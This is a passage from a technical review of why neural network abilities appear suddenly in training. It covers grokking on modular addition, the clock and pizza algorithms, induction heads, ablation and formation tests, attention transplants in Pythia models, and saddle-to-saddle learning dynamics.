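| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | low | drops suddenly | keeps falling | levels off |

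In the first phase, the network memorises its roughly 3,830 training pairs without using the key frequencies. In the second, which lasts 8,000 epochs, it gradually switches from memorised answers to the circuit for those same pairs, but neither the training loss nor the test loss reflects this change. In the third, weight decay removes what is left of the memorised answers, and the test loss drops only then.

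The network can still get unseen pairs wrong after the circuit has formed, because each answer's score is the sum of contributions from all parts of the network. Suppose that for some unseen pair, the circuit adds 5 to the score of the right answer, while the memorising part adds 8 to the score of a wrong one, so the network gives the wrong answer. Once the memorising part has shrunk and adds only 4, the network gives the right answer, even though the circuit hasn't changed.

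This supports two steps of the argument, that the ability depends on a circuit and that the circuit forms well before the ability appears. The causal evidence is stronger than a match in timing because both measures are ablations, repeated at each checkpoint. A stronger test would be to prevent the circuit from forming and check whether the ability still appears. Nanda and colleagues did roughly this when they found that their networks did not grok without weight decay or a similar constraint, but weight decay acts on every weight in the network, not only on the circuit.

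### Why the circuit replaces the memorised answers

The training loss is already close to zero when the circuit starts to form, so it isn't obvious why training goes on to build one. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, gave an explanation based on cost. With weight decay, training in effect minimises

prediction loss + α × ½ × (sum of the squared weights)

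where α sets the strength of the decay. Even when every training answer is right, the network can lower its prediction loss by raising the scores of the right answers, which takes larger weights. A circuit is efficient if it produces high scores with small weights. When two circuits both get the training pairs right, training can lower the total by strengthening the more efficient one and weakening the other.

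Which circuit is more efficient depends on the amount of data. Suppose that memorising takes half a unit of squared weights for each training pair, while the addition circuit takes 500 units however many pairs there are. With 600 pairs, memorising costs 300 units and is cheaper. With 3,830 pairs it costs 1,915, and the circuit is cheaper. The two cost the same at 1,000 pairs, which Varma and colleagues would call the critical dataset size. (These figures are invented, but the pattern is the one they measured. Networks that could only memorise, because the labels were random, needed larger weights the more pairs they had. Networks that used the addition circuit did not.)

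Grokking also requires the efficient circuit to be slower to learn, so that the network memorises first. Varma and colleagues checked this with a simple simulation of two competing circuits. The test loss fell straight away when both circuits were equally fast to learn, and it never fell when the general circuit was the less efficient one.

From this account they predicted two effects that, as far as they knew, nobody had reported. One is ungrokking. If a network has grokked and training continues on fewer pairs than the critical number, memorising becomes the more efficient option again, and the network should lose its ability to answer the pairs left out. The researchers trained networks on the whole table until the networks got everything right, then continued with a small part of it. When that part was below a certain size, accuracy on the remaining pairs fell to almost zero. This differs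 from the usual forgetting, in which networks lose old skills as they learn new ones, because the researchers had only taken examples away. As the theory also predicted, the strength of the weight decay made no difference to the final accuracy, because the decay applies to both circuits alike.

The other effect is semi-grokking, in which a network gets only some of the unseen pairs right. Near the critical size, the two circuits are about equally efficient, so the theory allowed for a network to end up with a mixture of both, but did not require it. Varma and colleagues trained 200 networks on between 1,500 and 2,050 pairs, and at least six ended up with partial accuracy, 83% in the example they show. Many others stayed at middling accuracy for millions of epochs before getting everything right.

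Ungrokking is strong evidence for the theory because researchers had correctly predicted what would happen to the ability if they changed which circuit was more efficient. But the theory doesn't predict when a network will grok or explain why the general circuit is slower to learn. It also depends on weight decay, which Power and colleagues had switched off in their best-known run. Varma and colleagues suspect that something else in ordinary training also favours efficient circuits, but more slowly.

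Efficiency alone may not be enough. Gu, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Progress Measures* that weight decay spaces the numbers evenly in the embedding, but that this helps with an unseen pair only if suitable training pairs are nearby in the table. The choice of training pairs therefore limits how accurate the network can become. Earlier experiments reached 100% accuracy because their randomly chosen pairs covered the table well. Gu and colleagues could lower the limit by choosing the pairs deliberately. If they are right, a developer who sees the general circuit forming still doesn't know how far the ability will extend.

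### The same task with a different algorithm

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found that a network slightly different from the one Nanda and colleagues decoded can add in another way. They call the algorithm described above the clock and the other one the pizza. When they fixed the attention to be the same for every input, their networks, which added modulo 59, learned the pizza.

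A pizza network also places the two numbers on a circle, but instead of multiplying it takes the point halfway between them:

midpoint = cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

The bracket gives a direction that depends only on the sum. All pairs with the same sum therefore have midpoints on one line through the centre, and the network has to find which line the midpoint is on. The lines divide the circle into thin slices, hence the name. The first factor can be negative, which puts the midpoint on the opposite side of the centre, but the network gets round this by using absolute values, which are easy for an MLP to compute. The score of an answer c comes out as approximately

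|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The second part is the clock's score, and the first part makes that score weaker for some pairs than for others. In the example with modulus 7 and frequency 1, a clock gives the right answer the same score for every pair that adds up to 5. A pizza gives it 0.90 for 2 and 3, but only 0.22 for 1 and 4, which are almost opposite on the circle. Their midpoint is so close to the centre that its direction is hard to read. Pizza networks make up for this by using several circles, because numbers that are opposite on one circle aren't on another. One of these networks got 32.8% of pairs right with a single circle and 91.4% with three.

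Zhong and colleagues could tell the two algorithms apart by whether the right answer's score depended on a − b. For each of the pizza network's three main circles, the pizza formula accounted for 99% of the variation in the scores and the clock formula for about 75%. They then varied the share of normal attention, as opposed to fixed attention. Below a certain share the networks mostly learned the pizza algorithm, and above it they mostly learned the clock. This threshold was higher for wider networks. Some networks seemed to use both algorithms, and many used neither. By a strict test, only 34% of the one-layer transformers arranged the numbers in circles, and only 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers did. Zhong and colleagues left it to later research to explain how the other networks add.

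This is a problem for anyone who hopes to decode a circuit once and then watch for it in other networks. Restricted loss leaves out everything that depends on a − b, which is part of the computation in a pizza network.

McCracken and colleagues reply that the clock and the pizza are two versions of one more abstract algorithm, which resembles the Chinese remainder theorem. That theorem lets us identify a number below 91 from its remainders after division by 7 and by 13. If the remainders are 3 and 10, the first allows 3, 10, 17 and so on, the second allows 10, 23, 36 and so on, and only 10 is on both lists. In the networks, each frequency narrows down the answer in a similar way, though less sharply. In the table for 2 + 3 modulo 7, the answers with positive scores at frequency 1 are 4, 5 and 6. At frequency 2 they are 1, 2 and 5, and at frequency 3 they are 0, 3 and 5. Only 5 is in all three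 groups. McCracken and colleagues report that this description fits clocks, pizzas and plain MLPs, including networks with up to four layers, where Zhong and colleagues had found few circles.

So the networks may have more in common than the details of their circuits suggest, and a measure based on what they share might work for all of them. One candidate is sparsity, meaning how few frequencies a network relies on, which a researcher can calculate without knowing which frequencies they are. Nanda and colleagues found that sparsity rose most sharply during cleanup, when the test loss was already dropping, so it would have given less warning than restricted loss.

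### Measures that do not need the finished circuit

A more basic limitation of restricted and excluded loss is that researchers need the key frequencies to calculate them, and Nanda and colleagues learned these from the finished network. Another training run may use different frequencies. According to Barez and colleagues, researchers usually derive progress measures from a finished mechanism. Nanda and colleagues write that they lack "a general notion of criticality" that would let them predict when a jump will come. They say larger models will need measures that don't depend on the task.

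Gu and colleagues propose a simpler measure, the average distance between the embeddings of consecutive numbers:

MED = (1/p) × the sum of ‖φ(i + 1) − φ(i)‖ for i from 0 to p − 1

where p is the modulus, φ(i) is the embedding of the number i, and φ(p) means φ(0). Nobody has to decode a circuit to calculate this. But it still assumes that the inputs are numbers with a natural order, and there is no such order for most of what a language model learns. Gu and colleagues recommend it because it changes almost exactly as the test loss does. That makes it a good substitute for the test loss and a poor early warning.

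In *Two Speeds of Learning*, Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026) go further and use only the task's right answers. They treat the network's final layer as a readout and everything before it as an encoder, which turns each input into a point in a high-dimensional space. They group the points by right answer, then measure how cleanly the groups separate by projecting the points onto fewer and fewer randomly chosen dimensions until flat boundaries can no longer separate the groups reliably. The critical dimension is the smallest number of dimensions at which separation still succeeds at least half the time. A lower critical dimension means the encoder is better organised.

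They tracked it in MLPs and transformers that learned modular addition, combinations of rearrangements, or sparse parity. In every case it fell gradually, starting before the test accuracy rose. About 20 to 80% of the total fall on the training examples came before grokking began, as did about 5 to 50% of the fall on the test examples. Meanwhile, the readout was adapting mainly to the training examples. This bias was much smaller when the researchers changed the setup so that a network no longer grokked.

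So some of the hidden progress is visible without decoding anything. It is less clear how useful this would be as a warning, because Chou and colleagues calculated these percentages after training, when they knew when grokking had begun and how far the critical dimension would fall in total. Someone in the middle of a run wouldn't know either of these things. If only 5% of the fall comes before the jump, it would also be easy to miss. According to Barez and colleagues, the evidence for another general measure, the local learning coefficient, is also largely retrospective.

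### How far grokking resembles the training of language models

In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced grokking in networks that worked with images, language and molecules, and could also remove it from arithmetic. They attribute grokking to a difference in how the training loss and the test loss depend on the overall size of the weights. The training loss is low for any size above a certain point, while the test loss is low only within a middle range. A network that starts with very large weights can fit its training examples immediately, but it does well on new ones only after its weights have shrunk into that range.

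But researchers needed unusual setups to get these results. Chou and colleagues re-examined an image experiment on recognising handwritten digits, which had multiplied the starting weights by more than four and used only 1,000 of the 60,000 available images for training. The network ended up with about 80% accuracy, on a task where a much older and simpler method gets close to 98%. Its encoder got worse early in training, the opposite of what happened in the arithmetic networks. With normal starting weights and all the data, the delay disappeared. Chou and colleagues conclude that the late improvement was the network recovering from a bad setup, not real grokking. Gu and colleagues did get ResNet-18, a standard image network with 18 layers, to grok, but on a dataset they had designed for it.

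Barez and colleagues say that language models train with quite different dataset sizes, weight decay and numbers of passes through the data, and that nobody has shown that the numerical results on grokking carry over to large-scale pre-training. The theory of Varma and colleagues gives a reason to expect a difference. In modular addition, a network has only two options, memorising or using the general circuit, so the switch is sharp. A language model needs many kinds of circuit, such as those for spelling, grammar and arithmetic, and Varma and colleagues expect these to vary widely in how efficient they are and how fast they form. There may then be no single moment when one solution replaces another.

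The long delay after memorisation is probably the part of grokking that matters least for language models, because, as Du and colleagues observed, they mostly don't fit their training text perfectly. Even without that delay, a network can improve suddenly after a long hidden build-up. In Barak and colleagues' main experiments, the networks got new examples at every step, so they had no fixed set to memorise, but most still plateaued before their errors dropped suddenly. When Nanda and colleagues gave their networks enough data to remove the gap between training and test loss, both losses still fell sharply some way into training.

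## Performance jumps traced to circuits in language models

Nobody has decoded a whole language model the way Nanda and colleagues decoded their small adding network. Researchers who suspect that a circuit caused a jump in a language model can usually describe only a few of its parts. They test the idea by interfering with those parts, using an ablation, a formation test or a transplant.

Ablating a circuit in the finished model shows whether the model needs it now, but not whether its formation caused the jump. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2023) compares some structures in networks to the human tailbone. Such a structure may have lost its use during training but still be so entangled with the rest of the network that removing it does damage.

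A formation test changes training so that the circuit forms earlier, later or not at all, and checks whether the ability's appearance changes in the same way. This comes closer to testing whether the circuit causes the ability, but it is hard to change training in a way that affects only one circuit.

A transplant is activation patching from a later checkpoint into an earlier one. If the earlier network can then do the task, it already had everything the task requires except the circuit.

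### Induction heads

The best-known case is the jump already mentioned, in which language models abruptly start to benefit more from text earlier in their input. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) traced it to induction heads, which are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. If the input is A B C A B, an induction head makes C more likely to come next, because C followed B earlier.

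An induction head can't do this alone. It depends on a previous-token head in an earlier layer, which attends from each position to the one before it and copies across which token is there. The list of numbers at C then records that C came after B. At the final B, the induction head's query matches positions that come after a B:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | A | B | C | A | B |
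| Added by the previous-token head | nothing | "after A" | "after B" | "after C" | "after A" |
| Match with the query from position 5 | no | no | yes | no | no |

The induction head therefore attends to position 3 and copies C. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains that the circuit needs two layers because the lists at C and at the final B have nothing in common at the start. One layer has to bring B's identity to C before a later layer can match it with the final B. The rule works for any tokens, so Olsson and colleagues could identify induction heads by giving models repeated random sequences.

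To measure the ability, they used what they call the in-context learning score:

score = (loss at the 500th token) − (loss at the 50th token)

averaged over many texts. If a model has a loss of 3.0 at the 50th token and 2.6 at the 500th, its score is −0.4. A more negative score means that the model benefits more from the additional text, though Olsson and colleagues often drop the minus sign. A difference of 0.4 means that the model typically gives the right token about one and a half times as much probability late in the text as it does early on.

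This difference jumped to about 0.4 in their models with more than one layer. For the large models, the jump came within the first 1 to 2% of training. Induction heads appeared at the same time, as did a small bump in the training loss. The bump is remarkable because most single abilities affect the loss far too little to be visible. One-layer models, which can't form the circuit, had no bump and never gained much from the additional text.

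The models' errors also changed as we would expect from induction heads. On the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, the models became better at completing the name "Dursley" when it came up again, but worse at predicting "Potter" in "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

This evidence shows only that the changes happen at the same time, and Olsson and colleagues point out that a common cause could explain that. Perhaps models learn at this point to combine layers in general, which would give them induction heads and several other mechanisms at once. The researchers also had only about 15 checkpoints for each large model, so two changes could fall in the same interval without being closely linked.

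They therefore ran a formation test. An induction head needs a second layer only because its keys have to reflect the previous token, so they built that into the architecture. In their "smeared key" models, each head uses a mixture of the current key and the one before it:

new key at position j = s × (key at j) + (1 − s) × (key at j − 1)

where s is a number between 0 and 1 that each head learns. In the example, the key at C now contains some of the key at B, so a head at the final B can find C without any help from an earlier layer. If induction heads drive the jump, one-layer models should now have it too, and they did. In models with two or more layers it came earlier than usual. This is good evidence that the difficulty of linking each token to the one before it had held the ability back. It is slightly weaker evidence for induction heads in particular, since smeared keys would help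 any mechanism that relies on pairs of neighbouring tokens.

Ablations support the narrower claim, at least in small models. Olsson and colleagues ran more than 50,000 ablations, each removing one attention head. They found that in small models without MLPs, induction heads produced almost all the in-context learning from the start of the jump to the end of training. Removing these heads also clearly reduced in-context learning in small models with MLPs, but that result is harder to interpret because heads and MLPs can produce in-context learning jointly.

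Olsson and colleagues did no ablations on their full-scale models. For those models, the evidence is mainly the matching times and the analogy with the small models, and the smeared key made less difference. They did find heads in a model with 13 billion weights that copied random sequences and also did something more abstract. One attended to the matching word in another language when the model translated a sentence. This makes it plausible that induction heads contribute to in-context learning in large models, but doesn't show how much. They rate the evidence that these heads account for most in-context learning in large models as "medium" and correlational.

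### How gradual parts can make a sudden circuit

The smeared key removes one obstacle to forming the circuit. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, wanted to find all of them. They trained two-layer transformers without MLPs on a simple matching problem. Each example showed two handwritten characters, each followed by a label, then repeated one of the characters, and the network had to give its label. The labels changed at random between examples, so memorising them didn't help. For a long time the networks only guessed between the two labels shown, and were right half the time. Then their accuracy rose abruptly to 99.99% as induction heads formed.

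Singh and colleagues repeated the training with parts of the circuit supplied ready-made. From the first step, they held some of the network's internal values at what a perfect circuit would produce, and let the network learn the rest. They call this clamping. When they supplied only the attention pattern of a previous-token head, the jump remained. When they supplied everything the first layer contributes, the jump still happened but took about 75,000 training iterations instead of 200,000. Only when they went further did it disappear. They concluded that three parts have to come together:

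- the previous-token head, which links each label to the character before it;
- the matching step, in which the induction head compares the current character with the earlier ones;
- the copying step, which passes the label to the output.

With any two of these in place, the network learned the third along a smooth curve, or nearly so.

The circuit depends on all three parts working together, so their contributions multiply rather than add. If each part has reached half its final strength, the product is 0.5³, or 12.5% of its final value. At 80% strength the product is 51%, and at 95% it is 86%. Each part also gets little useful feedback from training until the other two work, as in the simplified parity network of Barak and colleagues.

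This breakdown also explains when the jump comes. Adding more kinds of character delayed the jump by slowing only the matching step, while adding more labels delayed it by slowing only the copying step. Earlier research had mostly assumed that copying was the easy part.

The result offers only limited support for the argument about early warning, because the smooth curves come from runs in which the other parts were perfect from the start. In an ordinary run, the three parts develop together and each one's progress depends on the others, so someone watching them might not see three steady curves long before the jump.

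### Preventing a structure from forming

Smeared keys and clamping make a circuit easier to form, whereas Chen and colleagues tried to stop a structure from forming. They worked with BERT, an older kind of language model that fills in hidden words in a text instead of continuing it. Some of BERT's attention heads come to track grammatical relations. In "The bridge near the station collapsed", for instance, such a head might attend from "collapsed" to its subject, "bridge", rather than to the closer noun, "station".

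The researchers measured this syntactic attention by how often the strongest attention links matched a grammarian's analysis of the sentence. They tested the model's grammatical ability with BLiMP, a collection of sentence pairs in which only one sentence is grammatical. The loss fell steeply between about step 20,000 and step 30,000. Syntactic attention rose sharply at the start of that drop, and BLiMP scores did the same soon afterwards. The jumps remained when the researchers replaced these scores with continuous measures.

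For the formation test, they added a term to the training loss:

new loss = ordinary loss + λ × (attention between grammatically linked words)

Training discourages syntactic attention when λ is positive and encourages it when λ is negative. The results below are averages over three seeds after 100,000 steps. GLUE is a set of language-understanding tasks.

| Syntactic attention | Loss | GLUE | BLiMP |
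|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Discouraged throughout | 2.02 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Discouraged for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Encouraged throughout | 2.39 | 0.59 | 0.74 |

When Chen and colleagues penalized syntactic attention throughout training, neither the jump in attention nor the jump in grammatical ability clearly appeared. Their conclusion that the structure is necessary for handling complex grammar is a little too strong. The model still scored 0.67 on BLiMP, where guessing would give 0.50, so it learned a good deal of grammar in some other way, as they acknowledge. The penalty also made the model worse in general, which could account for part of the lower score.

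They did establish that interfering with the structure during training can prevent the jump, which ablating a finished model could not have shown. They also found that more of the structure doesn't mean more of the ability. Encouraging it left the BLiMP score unchanged, and across runs with different seeds, the strength of syntactic attention didn't correlate with what the models could do. Measuring it in a half-trained model would therefore reveal little about how good that model's grammar would become.

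When the researchers penalized syntactic attention, the model took up a different strategy at about step 6,000, which also lowered the loss. If they lifted the penalty before then, syntactic attention appeared sooner and more strongly than usual, and the model performed slightly better for a while, though the advantage faded with longer training. If they lifted it much later, the jump in syntactic attention never came. Models performed worst if the penalty ended during the change of strategy. So two structures can compete for the same role, and a developer who suppresses one may get the other.

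### Supplying the right attention

Recalling a fact also requires attention to the right words. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained a small transformer (44 million non-embedding parameters) on short biographies of invented people, each with six attributes, such as birthplace and employer. The researchers tested the model on sentences worded differently from those it had seen about that person, so it couldn't succeed by reciting.

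The model quickly learned which answers were common, for example which cities people tended to come from. Its loss then stopped improving at exactly the level of a model that had learned only these general frequencies and nothing about any individual. The length of this plateau grew almost in proportion to the number of people in the data. The model began to learn who was born where only after the plateau, and it did so gradually rather than in a sudden jump.

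Zucchet and colleagues suspected that a circuit was forming in the meantime. Recalling a birthplace works much like the Colosseum example, except that attention heads must first gather the parts of the person's name. Until the head that fetches the answer attends to the name, a wrong birthplace leads training to adjust how the model processes irrelevant words. The researchers found that attention from the answer's position to the name grew throughout the plateau.

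They then trained new models from scratch while forcing them to use the first model's attention patterns from different checkpoints. A new model given patterns from after the plateau had no plateau. Patterns from later in the plateau helped more than earlier ones. Patterns from the first 1,000 steps were worse than those of an untrained network, because at that stage the model attends to the words that indicate the type of answer rather than to the name.

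This is strong evidence that missing attention patterns caused the delay. It also fits the third step of the argument, because attention to names grew while the model's score did not change. However, as soon as the models had learned facts about particular people, they also started giving confident answers about people they had never encountered.

Researchers don't have this kind of control over what there is to learn in real language models, but they can transplant attention patterns between the models' checkpoints. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million weights, with ten seeds for each size. The models had four tasks: repeating a string, completing a word that had appeared earlier, continuing a numbered list, and working out who receives something.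 In the last task, a model might have to continue "Anna and Tom came home, and Tom gave the keys to" with "Anna".

The researchers used a single prompt for each test and counted the ability as present if the right token was the model's most likely answer. Every model had 154 checkpoints. To find the first one with the ability, they tested the middle checkpoint, discarded the half that couldn't contain the change, and repeated this with the remaining half, which takes about eight tests. This method works only if a model keeps an ability once it has it, and they checked that the models did.

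The probability of the right token usually stayed low and then rose sharply between two neighbouring checkpoints. All ten models of the two largest sizes learned to repeat a string, but some of the smaller ones never did. Zhao and colleagues had found that the random seed can determine whether an ability appears. Baherwani and colleagues found that the seed also affects when an ability appears, and that larger models learned it earlier on average.

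For the transplant, the researchers took the first checkpoint with the ability and the one just before it, usually 1,000 steps earlier. They ran both on the same prompt and replaced the earlier checkpoint's attention patterns with the later one's, one head at a time. They selected the 16 heads that had raised the probability of the right answer most, out of 384 in the largest model, and transplanted all 16 patterns together. This closed most of the gap between the two checkpoints, and the earlier one could do the task without further training. For repeating a string, the important heads included one that attends to the previous token and one that copies, as the account of induction heads predicts.

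The result shows that the earlier model could already use the information if its heads attended to the right place, but not that it nearly had the whole ability. The transplanted patterns came from the later model's processing of the same prompt, so in the example with the keys they directed the earlier model to "Anna". Working out where to attend is much of the task, and the later model had already done it. Baherwani and colleagues also chose the heads by their effect on the same answer they were measuring, which makes some improvement likely.

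Since nobody knows the ideal attention pattern for natural text, the researchers also built two artificial tasks in which the right pattern is known. In one, the network receives 16 random bits and has to produce 16 more, each the answer to a sparse parity problem with three relevant positions. The loss fell in steps, one each time the network learned which positions mattered for another output bit. In the step they examined closely, two attention heads changed together. When the researchers nudged all the heads towards the right positions from the start, the network learned the whole task smoothly and almost at once.

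In the other task, each new cell in a row depends on three neighbouring cells in the row before. The rule is equally simple for rows of any length, but in longer rows the network has to find those three cells among more others. With rows of 512 cells, it had learned nothing after 10,000 steps. With the nudge, it started to improve after about 100 steps, regardless of row length. Adding attention heads also helped in both tasks, perhaps because each head is another chance to find the right pattern. This would explain why larger models acquire such abilities sooner.

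### When an ability has no fixed set of parts

The explanations so far assume that we can identify the heads responsible for an ability, which is often difficult because several heads may do the same job. The networks of Singh and colleagues had eight heads in their second layer, and all of them behaved to some degree like induction heads. Removing the strongest head lowered accuracy by only about one percentage point, and removing any one of the others made almost no difference. But when Singh and colleagues switched off the other seven, the strongest head alone got about 98% of the answers right, and those seven did about as well without it.

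The heads involved can also vary from one prompt to the next. Baherwani and colleagues compared the 16 most important heads for each string that a model had to repeat. On average, two strings shared only about six of these heads. That is nearly five times the overlap expected by chance, so the model does reuse some heads, but it is far from using a single fixed circuit. The model also became able to repeat different strings at different times, so its general ability to repeat strings must have arrived less abruptly than its ability to repeat any one of them.

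Heads can also change their role, which is a harder problem. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) studied few-shot learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in its input. For example, a model should continue "hot, cold; tall, short; early," with "late". Many researchers had credited this ability to induction heads, but function vector heads are another candidate. Their output represents the task itself, such as "give the opposite". If researchers average that output over many prompts and add it to a model's activity, the model can often do the task even when the examples in its input are useless.

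Yin and Steinhardt compared induction heads and function vector heads in 12 models with between 70 million and 7 billion weights. They gave each model ten examples of a task and then a new case. Because the two kinds of head overlap somewhat, they removed induction heads while sparing the 2% of heads that scored highest as function vector heads, and then did the reverse. In models with more than a billion weights, removing induction heads reduced few-shot accuracy about as little as removing random heads, while removing function vector heads reduced it a lot. The gap between the two effects widened with model size.

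Olsson and colleagues had measured a different ability, so this result doesn't refute theirs. Their score was the difference in loss between late and early tokens. On that score, induction heads mattered more than function vector heads in most of the models above 345 million weights, though less clearly as size increased. In the smallest models, neither kind mattered noticeably more than random heads. The term "in-context learning" had been used for both abilities. Induction heads explain the sudden gain in the one Olsson and colleagues measured, but they explain little of the other in a large trained model.

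Induction heads and few-shot learning may still be connected through the history of training. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared sharply at around step 1,000 of 143,000, and few-shot accuracy began to rise at about the same time. Function vector heads emerged only from around step 16,000 and strengthened gradually until the end. Many had started out as induction heads. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that the simpler induction mechanism helps the model learn the better function vector mechanism, which then replaces it. If so, induction heads could have caused the first improvement in few-shot learning even though the finished model hardly needs them for it, and ablating them at the end of training would not reveal this. Yin and Steinhardt propose testing this by removing induction heads during training to see whether function vector heads still develop, but they haven't done it.

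The roles in a circuit can also stay the same while the heads that fill them change. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) traced circuits through 300 billion tokens of Pythia's training. One of the tasks was the same kind of problem as the one with Anna, Tom and the keys. The models solve it in three stages. Some heads detect which name has come up twice, others use this to steer attention away from it, and a last group, called name movers, attends to the remaining name and copies it.

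In the model with 160 million weights, one name mover head began doing its job after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped at 30 billion. The model kept solving the problem because other heads had taken over. To check whether the method had also changed, the researchers measured how much of the model's performance depended on each of the three stages at different checkpoints. The dependence stayed fairly steady, generally above 50% and, for the last stage, above 70%. The same stages appeared in models of up to 2.8 billion weights, with small differences.

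So an explanation based on what heads do can stay correct even when the particular heads change. For anyone monitoring training, this suggests looking for a function, such as copying the remaining name, wherever in the network it occurs. But Tigges and colleagues provide less evidence about what causes jumps than about what lasts after them. They found that the relevant heads formed just before the ability appeared or together with it, and inferred that the heads were responsible. They did not run a formation test, and they note that the circuits their method finds at early checkpoints, before a model can do the task, are generally not meaningful.

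All the abilities in these experiments are simple. The models learn to copy repeated text, continue a list, choose between two names, make a verb agree with its subject or recall where an invented person was born. Researchers chose these abilities because models with a few hundred million weights can learn most of them, so it was practical to train or test many models, and because they had some idea what to look for. Baherwani and colleagues leave open whether their findings extend to larger models and more complex abilities. Tigges and colleagues expect that harder tasks may behave differently, because there are more ways to solve them. Two models might then acquire the same ability through different circuits, as the clock and pizza networks did even for addition.

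## Why circuits form suddenly

Each explanation so far covers one kind of circuit. Induction heads form suddenly because three parts have to work together, and several other abilities appear only once attention settles on the right few words. These explanations don't let a developer predict what a new model will learn next. Researchers have proposed two more general theories of why training so often alternates between standstill and rapid change. Saddle-to-saddle learning describes the path the weights take during training, while singular learning theory describes which solutions they are likely to settle on.

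### Strong patterns first

We can picture the loss as the height of a landscape in which each position is a setting of the weights and training moves downhill. A saddle point is like a mountain pass, where the ground is level but falls away in some directions. The slope near a saddle is slight, so training makes little progress until the weights reach steeper ground. If training passes close to several saddles in turn, the loss has long plateaus with steep drops between them.

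Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, worked this out exactly for a very simple case, a linear network with two layers of weights. The network multiplies its input by one table of weights and the result by another. It can compute only what a single table could, but it learns differently. Saxe and colleagues split the training data into independent patterns, each with a strength s that measures how closely a group of inputs goes with a group of outputs. In an example from their 2018 paper, *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, the network learns the properties of a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. The difference between animals and plants is a stronger pattern than the difference between birds and fish, because it accounts for more of the data.

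Let u be how much of a pattern the network has picked up, starting near zero and ending at s. It is the product of a weight in the first layer and a weight in the second, and training changes each weight in proportion to the other. If the two weights are equal, then in suitable units of time

rate of change of u = 2u(s − u)

Growth is slow at first because u is small, and it stops when u reaches s. Getting halfway takes about

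(1/2s) × ln(s/u₀)

where u₀ is the starting value, so stronger patterns come first. Suppose "animal or plant" has strength 3, "bird or fish" has strength 1, and both start at one millionth. The error below is the sum of the squared distances from the two target strengths.

| Time | "Animal or plant" learned | "Bird or fish" learned | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.0007% | 10.0 |
| 2 | 5% | 0.005% | 9.1 |
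| 3 | 96% | 0.04% | 1.0 |
| 4 | 100% | 0.3% | 1.0 |
| 5 | 100% | 2% | 0.96 |
| 6 | 100% | 14% | 0.74 |
| 7 | 100% | 55% | 0.21 |
| 8 | 100% | 90% | 0.01 |

Between times 3 and 5 the error hardly changes, but the second pattern grows about sevenfold in each unit of time. Smaller starting weights lengthen the wait without slowing the rise. If both patterns started at a millionth of a millionth, the second would take twice as long to get halfway, but going from 10% to 90% would still take 2.2 units. A network with a single layer of weights instead learns all patterns at the same rate, along a smooth curve.

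A network can also develop temporary errors during training. In the example with the four living things, it starts predicting that a salmon can fly, because it has learned what animals have in common but not yet how fish differ from birds.

For a linear network, anyone with the training data can calculate the patterns and their strengths before training starts, and so predict what the network will learn, in which order and roughly when. This prediction requires a complete list of patterns, which researchers don't have for human language.

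### Attention heads and deeper networks

Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, extended the theory to other designs, including simplified attention without the softmax. They proved that wherever a small network gets stuck in training, a larger one of the same design can get stuck too, computing the same function. A wide network on a plateau therefore behaves like a narrower one. At each drop in the loss, it starts using one or a few more units, such as neurons or attention heads.

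In linear networks, the strengths of the patterns determine what the network learns next. In the simplified attention network, this depends on which head happened to start with the largest weights. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with a weight v that grows at a rate of v², the same rule as in the simplified parity network of Barak and colleagues. If one head starts at 0.010 and another at 0.009, the first reaches 1 at time 99, when the second is only at 0.08.

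What shortens a plateau depends on which of the two mechanisms causes it, as Zhang and colleagues confirmed in simulations. Adding heads shortened the plateaus in the attention network, because with more heads the largest starting weights lie closer together. Widening a linear network made little difference. Making all the patterns equally strong removed every plateau except the first in the linear network, but only shortened those in the attention network. The effect of adding heads fits what Baherwani and colleagues saw, though they suggested a different reason for it.

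Zhang and colleagues analysed the course of training only for networks with two layers of weights. They also expect no such stages in networks that start with large random weights, or generally in networks built from tanh units, an older type of neuron.

*A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks* (Rawal and DeWeese, 2026) calculates how long the first plateau lasts in deeper networks. Its length depends mainly on how many layers start with very small weights, not on the total number of layers. If those weights have size ε, the plateau's length grows as ln(1/ε) with two such layers, as 1/ε with three and as 1/ε² with four. For ε = 0.01, that is 4.6, 100 and 10,000, ignoring constant factors. The calculation requires some direct correlation between the inputs and the right answers, so it doesn't cover sparse parity, where no single bit is correlated with the answer.

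It is less clear whether the patterns then arrive one at a time. In *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks*, Bantzis, Simon and Jacot (2026) studied networks of ReLU units, a common type of neuron that turns negative numbers into zero. They proved that on the best route away from the first saddle, one pattern increasingly dominates the deeper layers. In layer 16, it is at least twice as strong as any other. But Rawal and DeWeese found that in networks that output a single number, several features of the task leave the first saddle together, in proportions fixed by the data.

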